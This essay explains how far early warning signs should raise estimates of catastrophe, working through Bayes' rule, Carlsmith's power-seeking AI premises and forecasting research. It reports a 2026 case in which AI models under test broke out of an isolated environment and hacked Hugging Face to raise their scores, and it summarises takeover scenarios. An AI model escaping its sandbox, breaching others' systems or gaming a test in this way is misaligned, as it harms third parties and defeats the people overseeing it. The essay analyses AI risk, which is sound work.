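# How much early warning signs should raise the probability of a catastrophe scenario

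## The question and the probability needed to answer it

Forecasts of catastrophe usually describe a series of stages. Somebody builds a dangerous technology, it misbehaves, the safeguards fail, and a small accident grows into a large one. Sometimes one of the early stages, or something like it, happens, and people have to decide how much more likely the later stages have become. Engineers face this problem when they find a stuck valve in a nuclear plant, and seismologists face it when they record a small earthquake where they fear a big one. The most active dispute of this kind is now about artificial intelligence. Much of the dispute depends on judgement, but simple probability theory puts firm limits on how far an early sign can raise an estimate.

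*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had put the models in an environment it considered highly isolated, with access only to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems, and from there reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had information relevant to the test on its servers. They hacked into the company and obtained information that raised their scores, though the immediate harm was limited.

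Writers on AI catastrophe had already described similar events. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists hacking among the ways an AI system might gain power over people, since a system that breaks into computers easily can steal money and information or take over automated infrastructure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of AI development. In its January 2027 chapter, a company's safety team finds that its newest model could, if it escaped, hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. *AI 2027* adds that this finding doesn't show whether the model would "want" to do so. Neither text matches the Hugging Face case exactly, but both clearly resemble it.

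ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes the incident as a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned of existential risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the break-in a warning shot. Other experts saw ordinary trial and error in cybersecurity and no cause for panic. Some pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the outcome should not have been very surprising. Even if all of these people are right about the incident, a narrower question remains: if someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% the day before the news, what should the figure be the day after?

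### Stages, precursors and the shape of a risk

Accident engineers call events like this precursors. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004), a chapter in a volume from the US National Academy of Engineering, gives two definitions. At the workshop behind the volume, a precursor meant any event that must occur for an accident to happen in a given scenario. Corcoran defines it more loosely, as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. The standard example is the relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which stuck open in 1979 and helped cause a partial meltdown. Valves of that kind had stuck open before. Each time, one ingredient of a meltdown was present, but the operators did not misread the symptoms as they did in 1979.

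Together, the two definitions make a precursor an observed event that is either a stage of a catastrophe scenario or a smaller or partial version of a stage. A stage is an event that must happen for a given scenario to run to its end. The difference between whole and partial stages causes considerable difficulty later, because the cleanest mathematical result applies only to whole stages.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, describes two pure cases of how stages can combine. A conjunctive scenario needs all of several stages to happen, so it can't be more probable than its least probable stage. If five stages each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 33%. A disjunctive risk can come about by any one of several routes, so it is at least as probable as the most likely route. If three independent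 routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 27%.

The entry gives Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one, but concedes that both are simplifications. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. The two structures can also apply at different levels of the same problem. An online essay, *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, treats the risk from any particular AI project as conjunctive and relatively low, and the risk from all projects over time as disjunctive and so higher. Someone can therefore think each project will probably turn out fine and still worry a lot about the total risk.

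### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard tool for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. It needs a prior, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing the new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. With D for the disaster and E for the evidence, the rule reads:

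odds of D after seeing E = odds of D before × P(E given D) / P(E given not D)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is useless for this question, however dramatic it is. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

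The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real numbers. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000 died during the year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one of them died is 0.87%, or odds of about 1 to 114. Learning that the person was at least 75 years old raises that probability, because 57% of those who died were that old, compared with only 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11 and the probability of death to 8.2%.

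Strong evidence for an improbable claim often leaves the claim improbable. A likelihood ratio of ten is large, and in most arguments about AI no one has evidence that strong backed by counts. Yet the person in the example still had a better than 90% chance of surviving the year.

The relative risk is the probability of catastrophe given that a sign appears, divided by the probability before anyone knows whether it will appear. In the example it is 8.2% divided by 0.87%, or about 9.4. When the catastrophe is rare, the relative risk is close to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is in futures with the catastrophe than in futures without it. People who ask how much a piece of news should change their estimate usually want the relative risk, because it compares their estimate after the sign with their estimate before.

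### What a confirmed stage is worth

By definition, the probability of D given E is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both happen is P(D) multiplied by P(E given D). Dividing through by P(D) gives the relative risk:

P(D given E) / P(D) = P(E given D) / P(E)

Now let the evidence be a stage, A, that the disaster cannot do without. Every future that ends in D passes through A, so P(A given D) is 1, and the formula shrinks to:

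P(D given A) = P(D) / P(A)

Counting possible futures gives the same result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 futures end in disaster, so the risk is 5%, and that all 50 pass through stage A. If 900 futures pass through A, its probability is 90%. When A happens, the other 100 futures are ruled out, and the risk rises to 50 in 900, or 5.6%, an increase by a factor of 1.11. If only 100 futures pass through A, its probability is 10%, and when it happens the risk rises to 50 in 100, a tenfold increase. The size of the increase depends only on how probable the stage was beforehand.

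How much a stage should raise the probability of the catastrophe depends on how surprising the stage was to the person making the estimate. How frightening the stage is doesn't matter by itself, and neither does the number of stages still to come, because their improbability is already in the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a medical example. Even if every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, chest pain would be far better evidence of a heart attack because it is much less common than shortness of breath.

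Most signs are not strictly necessary for the disaster, but the formula still yields a ceiling. The chance that D and E both happen cannot be larger than the chance of D alone. So for any sign at all:

P(D given E) ≤ P(D) / P(E)

A sign that someone gave a 50% chance of appearing can at most double their estimate of the disaster's probability, and one they gave an 80% chance can raise it by at most a quarter. The actual increase is smaller to the extent that the disaster could have happened without the sign. In the mortality example, 6% of Americans were 75 or older, so the relative risk could be at most 16.6. It was actually 9.4 because 43% of the people who died were younger than 75.

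The ceiling's usefulness depends on how specifically the sign is described. Anyone would have given a minute probability to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face over one weekend in July 2026, and a ceiling of one divided by a minute number rules out nothing. But nearly all of that detail is irrelevant to whether a catastrophe happens, so it lowers P(E) and P(E given D) by the same factor and cancels out of the relative risk. The ceiling becomes informative when the description is about as general as the original warning, such as "an AI system breaks out of a test and into somebody else's network before the end of 2027". To use the ceiling honestly, forecasters have to remember what probability they gave to that general description, or preferably have written it down.

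There is also a price to pay for raising an estimate when a sign appears. The probability of disaster beforehand is a weighted average of what it will be if the sign appears and what it will be if the sign stays away:

P(D) = P(E) × P(D given E) + P(not E) × P(D given not E)

If seeing a warning sign would raise the probability of a disaster, not seeing it must lower that probability. Suppose someone puts the disaster at 10% and is 90% confident that the sign will appear. If seeing it would raise their estimate to 11%, not seeing it must lower the estimate to 1%, since 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. The fall is nine times as large as the rise because the sign is nine times as likely to appear as not. If the sign is a stage the disaster must pass through, its absence lowers the probability to zero. Someone who confidently expects a sign therefore learns much more from its absence than from its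 arrival, provided they predicted it by a certain date, since otherwise it could still appear later.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is probably the most careful attempt to put numbers on the stages of an AI catastrophe. It considers one scenario, in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power for themselves and end up permanently disempowering humanity. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining and keeping power over people would work. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

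The argument has six premises, all about what will be true by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it, so we can multiply them. For each premise, the last column applies the rule for a confirmed stage, giving the probability of the whole scenario once that premise and all earlier ones have turned out true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Whole story, once true up to here |
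|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with high impact, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
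| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Before any premise is confirmed, the product of the six probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5% (and raised to more than 10% in a May 2022 note). The first premise is the most visible of the six, since it is about whether the technology arrives. Confirming it raises the total to 7.9%, and confirming the second as well raises it to 9.9%. The arrival of powerful planning machines that the whole world wants to build does not quite double the risk, because Carlsmith already thought both developments likely and most of his doubt is about the later premises.

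The third premise multiplies the total by two and a half, and it is also the hardest to observe. It compares the difficulty of two kinds of engineering, and no single event could settle it the way a product launch could settle the first premise. Carlsmith says he finds this comparison much harder to think about than the difficulty of building a *fully* reliable system. The fourth premise does describe events, but its threshold is a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith estimates is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even after damage on that scale, he gives only a 40% chance that the problem would grow until everyone was disempowered, because people might still respond effectively.

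These figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient at the time. Confirming the first premise raises the total by 2.8 points, which is less than Carlsmith's own estimate could vary. The ratios are more stable than the totals, because anyone who gives the first premise 65% has to multiply their total by 1.54 when it comes true, whether they started from 1% or 10%.

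If one of the six premises turned out to be false, the scenario as written could not happen, and its probability would fall to zero. Some danger from power-seeking AI would remain, because the premises don't cover every case. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the cases they leave out. The report also says that Carlsmith would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, on learning that one or more premises were false, which is roughly consistent with the arithmetic.

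### Why real cases are harder

The table has no entry for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The nearest is the fourth premise, but that premise is about deployed systems, whereas OpenAI's models were in a test, and the harm was far below a trillion dollars. The incident might also bear a little on the first premise, because it showed planning and hacking skill. The break-in was a partial version of a stage, so the ceiling applies instead of the exact formula.

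Corcoran describes an accident as its precursor plus some aggravating factors, minus some protective ones. This fits the case well, since Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. But small versions of an event also tend to be far more common than large ones. Corcoran reports a rule of thumb, drawn from anecdotal experience, that cases become about ten times as common with each step down in severity, from accidents to near misses to infractions. A more common event was more probable beforehand, so the most it can raise the probability of a catastrophe is smaller.

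Suppose a person starts at 5% and had given a 60% chance to some break-in of this general kind by the end of 2026. The break-in can raise their estimate to at most 5% divided by 0.6, or 8.3%. The actual estimate also depends on the share of disastrous futures in which such a break-in would have happened by then. If that share is 80%, the estimate rises to 6.7%. A second person also starts at 5% but had given the break-in only a 20% chance, and thinks that 40% of the disastrous futures would have included it by then. That person's estimate should rise to 10%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows where two reasonable people could disagree after reading the same news. They could also disagree about whether the break-in was any more likely in the disastrous futures than in the harmless ones. If it was equally likely in both, neither person's estimate should change.

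Carlsmith's probabilities are for 2070, so a stage that is almost certain to happen by then might still surprise people by happening as early as 2026. Early arrival cannot go into the exact formula, because a disaster in the 2060s does not require its first stage to happen forty years earlier. It mostly changes the estimate of *when* a catastrophe might come. It affects *whether* one comes only to the extent that an early start leaves people less time to prepare or makes the later stages more likely in some other way.

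The stages may also be correlated. The formula for a confirmed stage allows for this, provided that each probability in the chain is conditional on the ones before it. But Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In that case, the original product was too low. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on another staged analysis of AI risk, notes more generally that "linear" models of risk have philosophical limitations.

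When disaster can happen by several routes, each stage of any one route has less effect on the total risk. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 5% from a scenario that requires stage A and 5% from an unrelated route, and that A has a 50% chance of happening. If A happens, the risk from the first scenario doubles to 10% and the other stays at 5%, so the total rises to roughly 15%. That is a relative risk of 1.5, compared with 2 if A were necessary for any disaster. If A fails to happen, the total falls to 5% rather than to zero. People who believe in many routes should therefore change their estimate less than people who believe in a single chain, whether or not a given sign appears, although their estimate may well be higher both before and after.

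People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions from an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Some hold that foreseeable signs should already be counted, so anyone who expected AI systems to misbehave in small ways before large ones should have included most of the bad news in their estimate years ago. Others argue that the risk remains low even after the early stages have come true, because so much else would still have to happen. Critics of that argument reply that multiplying the stages understates the risk, because the stages are correlated, the individual probabilities tend to be set too low, and a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. Some also think a warning sign can lower the risk, since a frightening but survivable event may lead people to take precautions they would otherwise have put off.

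## The view that foreseeable signs should already be counted

The fullest case for counting signs before they appear is *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay that Carlsmith published in 2023, two years after the report with the six premises. He had noticed that when a company released a new AI model and people found it better than the last one, many who had never worried about an AI catastrophe started to worry. If the model surprised them, the change made sense. But Carlsmith thought anyone could see by then that AI would keep improving, and that people who expected the improvement should already have been worried. By the same reasoning, someone who thought in early 2026 that an AI system would probably break out of a test before long should have been nearly as worried the day before the Hugging Face incident as the day after.

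### Today's probability is an average

The argument rests on conservation of expected evidence, the previous section's rule that a person's probability today must be a weighted average of the probabilities they might hold later. If that average were higher, they would already have reason to raise today's probability.

Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be what they would call "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. A scary-smart model would raise it by 8 points, and one that isn't would lower it by 32. The rise is four times as likely as the fall but a quarter of the size, so the average change is zero.

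This person can rationally be 80% confident that they will soon be more worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book with Soares, once remarked on Facebook that someone slightly better at using Bayes' rule would see other people's beliefs drift in predictable directions while their own followed a random walk. Lewis (2023) replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that only the average change has to be zero. In January 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed should have expected that the next piece of news would probably favour him. In Lewis's illustration, good news raises the estimate to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%, so the average stays at 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad.

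According to Carlsmith, people go wrong because they never work out the average. Asked about the chance of catastrophe, they go by how they feel today and say 10%. Or they consider the cases separately but coolly, giving 20% if GPT-6 turns out scary smart and 10% if it doesn't, for 18% overall. When GPT-6 then arrives and frightens them, they jump to 50%.

A clever opponent could take money from such a person. While still calm, the person expects that a ticket paying $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20 if GPT-6 is scary smart, so they would agree to sell one for $30 on that condition. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 and have lost $20 by their own reckoning. One reader of the essay objected that nobody has to accept bets like this, which is true, and bets on the end of the world are hard to collect anyway. But the person has also been choosing how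 much effort to put into the problem, and may regret those choices too.

### No more than a 1 in x chance

By the same principle, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for a claim will ever grow x-fold. For example, they should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold.

Suppose someone puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that they will one day put it at 10%. Even if their estimate fell to zero in every other case, their average future estimate would be 2%, so they should already be at 2% or higher. It doesn't matter when they reach 10% or whether they stay there, because the average can use their estimate from the first time they reach it. This rule is the ceiling from the previous section, with the person's own future belief as the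 sign.

Someone who gives the scenario a 1% probability must therefore be at least 50% confident that they will never reach 2%, and at least 90% confident that they will never reach 10%, whatever the next models can do and however many experts resign in protest. Carlsmith asks readers who dismiss the risk whether they are that sure. For someone who accepts the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of one in five million, the chance of ever passing 0.2% could be at most 0.01%.

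The rule also applies to people who are waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Carlsmith imagines someone who will keep their estimate below one in a thousand until the argument for AI risk appears in a journal like *Nature*. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, then that possibility alone should put today's estimate above one in a thousand. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from early 2026, Carlsmith suggests that people who dismiss the risk ask themselves what would change their minds and how likely that is to happen, then check their current estimate against the answer.

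The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. If they put the chance of doom at 99.99%, they put the chance of survival at 0.01%. Dropping to 99% doom would raise the chance of survival a hundredfold, so they should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall that far. Carlsmith also recalls a worrier who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only *a priori* arguments for comfort. This violates conservation of expected evidence, because the absence of expected alarms has to lower his estimate of doom.

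Another reader of the essay showed that the rule has no equivalent for falling probabilities. Someone whose estimate is 10% can think it 60% likely to fall to 5%, provided they also see a 40% chance that it will rise to 17.5%. A sceptic can therefore expect to become much less worried, but not much more worried.

### Carlsmith's own correction

Carlsmith's main example of the mistake is his own estimate of 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive, which implied that once they existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he didn't expect to feel that confident when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be "more than 8% scared", and he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

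The 1 in x rule implies that in 2021 he should have put the chance of ever doubling his estimate at no more than 50%. He wonders whether he has seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify the change, and acknowledges that he may simply have been wrong.

The correction is also smaller than it sounds. If he still gave the systems a 65% chance of arriving, a total risk of 10% implies a risk of about 15% once they exist, or 85% confidence of safety. A reader who found 92% absurd might not find 85% much better, though he gave the 10% only as a lower limit, so his actual estimate of the risk may have been higher.

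In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a newer estimate as he was about to join one of the companies building advanced AI. He wrote that the technology has a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no deadline, so it can't be compared directly with the one for 2070, and it could mean anything from 10% to 99%. In his 2021 report, he had argued that numbers are more useful than phrases like "significant risk", and by that standard the newer estimate is less useful. He also said that he had spent much of the past year writing up the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and that thinking it through in detail had made him more pessimistic.

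### Belief and gut reaction

Carlsmith traces the mistake to a gap between what people believe when they think about it and what feels real to them. He had known for years that AI models improve steadily as developers train them with more computing power, and he expected them to improve fast. Part of him was still surprised when he tried the new models of early 2023.

In a clearer case that April, researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town resembling the computer game *The Sims*, and the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. After reading the paper, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that we are living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that he was very likely to see something like this one day, so he learned almost nothing new from it.

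He compares this to young men going off to war. Before leaving, they might have agreed that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die. They still came back with a very different picture of war, partly because their earlier one had been abstract.

To correct for this, he says people should ask how worried they would be with the system in front of them, rather than how worried they are now, and then weight the answer by the chance that somebody will build it. When news arrives, they can ask whether they would have predicted it. If so, a strong reaction mostly means that their old estimate left out something they knew. Some change is still reasonable, since they weren't certain, but the 1 in x rule keeps it small.

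### When worry can predictably grow

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect the evidence to reassure them, because they expect it to point towards the truth. Carlsmith thinks sceptics who keep getting more worried should treat this as a red flag. There are exceptions, and one may apply to AI.

He borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill everyone aboard. The passenger's risk of death is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% after a mile, when no sign appears. So the passenger expects to become more worried about dying, even though they will probably survive.

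Carlsmith's 2021 figures follow the same pattern. On those figures, there was a 65% chance that the systems would arrive by 2070, which would raise the risk from 5% to about 8%, and a 35% chance that they wouldn't, which would lower it to zero. A reasonable person could therefore expect to grow more worried as AI advanced, but only by about three points. AI improving on schedule doesn't justify a jump to 50%, just as seeing no sign doesn't justify one for the boat passenger.

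The example works only if nobody can tell a big waterfall from a small one until late. Carlsmith thinks some AI dangers may be like this, with everything looking fairly fine until shortly before things go wrong, but he expects many others to give clues. People who treat break-ins and deceptive behaviour as clues accept that at least some of the evidence comes early, so they have to count good behaviour as evidence too.

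How much the absence of a warning sign should change someone's estimate depends on what they predicted. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of two theories about the war in Ukraine. One holds that each new type of weapon the West sends has a 2% chance of provoking Vladimir Putin into a nuclear strike, and the other puts the chance at zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons arrive without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, someone who thinks each new AI model carries a small chance of disaster learns little from a few uneventful releases, while someone who predicted that the next model would probably misbehave learns much more if it doesn't.

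People who expect a sign should also still respond to news. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculates that an estimate that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time will take an average of 2,500 moves to reach 0% or 100%. If the answer becomes clear over ten years, that is four or five moves a week. One critic answered that the result depends on when the evidence arrives. If a disaster could strike without warning at any time in those ten years, the estimate would fall by about a tenth of a point each week, then jump to 100% if the disaster happened. Both patterns satisfy conservation of expected evidence. Kwa and the critic later agreed that frequent small changes are reasonable for people who follow AI closely, though Kwa advises against forcing them.

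### Whether to trust future fear

This view assumes that the future self is a better judge than the present one. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying who knows that, once on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because the change will come from fear of being on the plane rather than from new evidence.

He calls it a judgement call which self to trust, and mostly sides with the later one, who will have seen more of the future. He applies this in both directions, so if his future self finds an advanced AI less frightening than expected, his present self should take that seriously too. But he admits that people get used to things quickly and may feel calm about a machine that would have terrified them ten years earlier.

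The flying example shows a weakness in Carlsmith's correction. A nervous passenger can check the fear against crash statistics, but there are no comparable statistics for superhuman AI. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10% at least partly by imagining how afraid he would be. That fear might reflect a better grasp of what such a machine could do, or it might be exaggerated like the passenger's. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't help determine which, because it applies only to changes that come from learning something.

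Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, gives a more solid reason in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*. In the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10%, partly because he expected much more time to prepare, perhaps 40 or 50 years. He has since learned that progress is far faster and the schedule shorter, which other people can check.

Other people's growing fear also needs careful interpretation. Those who were alarmed early often feel vindicated when sceptics move towards their view, but Lewis shows that this movement can mean little. Suppose a well-informed crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and nine of them happen. Somebody who said 99% every time will see the crowd move towards them nine times out of ten, and will look far-sighted. Yet they did worse than the crowd on the standard scoring rules, because they lost more on the one miss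 than they gained on the other nine.

### People who never had a worked-out prior

Several readers of Carlsmith's essay doubted that anyone has a probability for every future state of mind. Carlsmith largely agrees. He imagines someone pestered into giving the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10^50 and changes it to one in 10^40 a second later. Under the rule, such a change should almost never happen, but the rule isn't useful here because the first number was just a way of saying "no".

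Estimates of AI risk involve more thought than that, but they are still unsteady. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific. Someone who follows the principle should rarely keep swinging like this for long. They can give a move from 20% to 30% a probability of at most two-thirds, and a move back at most seven-eighths, so ten round trips in a row should have a chance of less than half a percent. Grace suggests that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a sudden rise in someone's estimate after a dramatic event may partly be another of these swings.

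Large rises do happen. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports a rise from 3.38% about a year earlier. By the 1 in x rule, the chance of ever rising that far was at most 19%, so the rise is unusual but only weak evidence of a mistake. The 3.38% had been heavily discounted from an original calculation of 37.5%, which seemed far too high to the writer. The economist Noah Smith has also become more worried. In an interview with Shapira, who hosts debates on AI doom, he discussed how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had contributed to the change. Whether Smith made Carlsmith's mistake depends on how likely he had thought such agents were, and few people record such estimates.

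Carlsmith advises people who failed to count a sign in advance to say "oops" and move to whatever estimate now seems right. Someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% today has made a change that, by the old estimate, had at most a 1% chance of happening. At least one of the two estimates is probably wrong, and it may well be the old one, so lowering the new one just to make the old one look better would be a mistake. Carlsmith suggests checking whether the earlier self knew something that the later one has forgotten. But he thinks embarrassment and group loyalty keep people from updating far more than respect for their old numbers does, and he asks those who worried early not to make fun of people who change their minds.

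## The view that the unconfirmed stages keep the risk low

Carlsmith advises people whose old estimate was too low to say "oops", but many sceptics deny that theirs was. They accept that AI systems have become very capable and that some have misbehaved, but they expected something of the kind. They think the stages that would turn misbehaviour into catastrophe are the improbable ones.

Suppose a scenario has five stages. A sceptic gives each of the first three a 90% chance, the fourth 5% and the fifth 10%, assuming in each case that the earlier stages have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.36%. If the first three stages happen, only the last two factors remain, and the probability rises by about 0.14 percentage points to 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

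Real scenarios may well follow this pattern. The stages people see first will tend to be the probable ones, because improbable things mostly don't happen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project in which people worried about AI debated sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions). The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and a 0.12% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by then. If one person held both estimates, the arrival of such an AI could raise their probability of catastrophe to at most 0.13%.

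This defence works only for sceptics who called the early stages easy *beforehand*. A sceptic who gave each of the three a 50% chance would have started at 0.06%, and should have raised that eightfold, to 0.5%, as the stages happened. Sceptics who expected the early stages also end up at 0.5%, but their estimate has barely changed.

The sceptic in this example must also accept a large change later. If the fourth stage happens, the risk rises from 0.5% to 10%. A sceptic who then lowers the probability of the fifth stage to 0.5% is changing the premises to protect the conclusion. So anyone who relies on the unconfirmed stages has to say which of them is improbable and what would count as evidence against that.

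### Why detailed stories feel likely

Sceptics can also explain why other people find the late stages easy to believe. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

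Rewording the question helped less than the two psychologists expected. When the plain option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of a new group still rated it as less likely than the option that she was a bank teller and a feminist. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Practising doctors did worse on a medical version, with an average error rate of 91%. For example, they tended to rate partial paralysis *with* shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis in a patient with a blood clot in the lung.

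Linda's feminism fits her personality. The parts of a catastrophe story usually fit together because one causes the next, which has a similar effect. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age condition applied to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%.

The experiment closest to catastrophe forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension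 and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension, so adding a condition more than tripled the estimate. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension *without* an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. Their estimate for the first then raises their estimate for the second. An invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations quite likely, and this raised people's estimates of the chance that both would happen.

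Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the 2023 project, found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through many detailed scenarios for a country's future, they found so many of them plausible that the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

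Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI system will break out of a test, copy itself onto other computers and then take over a power grid. If it breaks out, the probability of the whole scenario no longer has to be multiplied by the probability of a breakout. The probability of the takeover *given* a breakout doesn't change, unless the breakout revealed something new about the system or the forecaster had predicted it much more confidently than the sceptics had. Readers still tend to find the takeover prediction more convincing because the first stage came true.

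The psychologists' explanation implies that a breakout shouldn't change the estimates of readers who judged the original story by asking how likely a takeover would be after a breakout. Those readers had already made the mistake of treating the breakout as certain.

### Many steps to extinction, and many to survival

The superforecasters' reasons follow the five-stage example closely. One wrote of "many steps to get from (A) now to (Z) extinction", many of them with quite low probabilities. Others said that somebody would first have to build a superintelligence, and it would have to be malevolent or have faulty goals. People would then have to lose control of it completely, and it would have to be determined to kill everybody. They added that humans are resilient and live in very different places. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real-life examples, and one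 compared the worry to the fear of the Y2K bug.

A scenario with many steps is not necessarily unlikely. Ten steps at 99% each still give about a 90% chance of reaching the end, and a scenario's author can divide it into more or fewer steps. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends on the steps they consider hard, above all that an AI would want to kill everyone and that it would be able to. Whether an AI would be able to is difficult to test safely, so any evidence would have to come from much smaller events, such as the development of new lethal technologies.

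The worried participants applied the same reasoning to survival. Their first listed reason for concern was that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. One of them wrote, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Each side could restate most of the other's arguments, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left this one out when they listed the best arguments for concern.

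The disagreement over which stages to list may be the most important one, because the two sides cannot both be right about the same list. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, it is avoided when any one of them fails to happen. The worried participants instead list what must go right to avoid disaster, with researchers solving a hard technical problem, companies resisting the temptation to hurry, and governments coordinating. If there are five such requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting them all is 59%. If missing any one of them meant disaster, the risk would be 41%.

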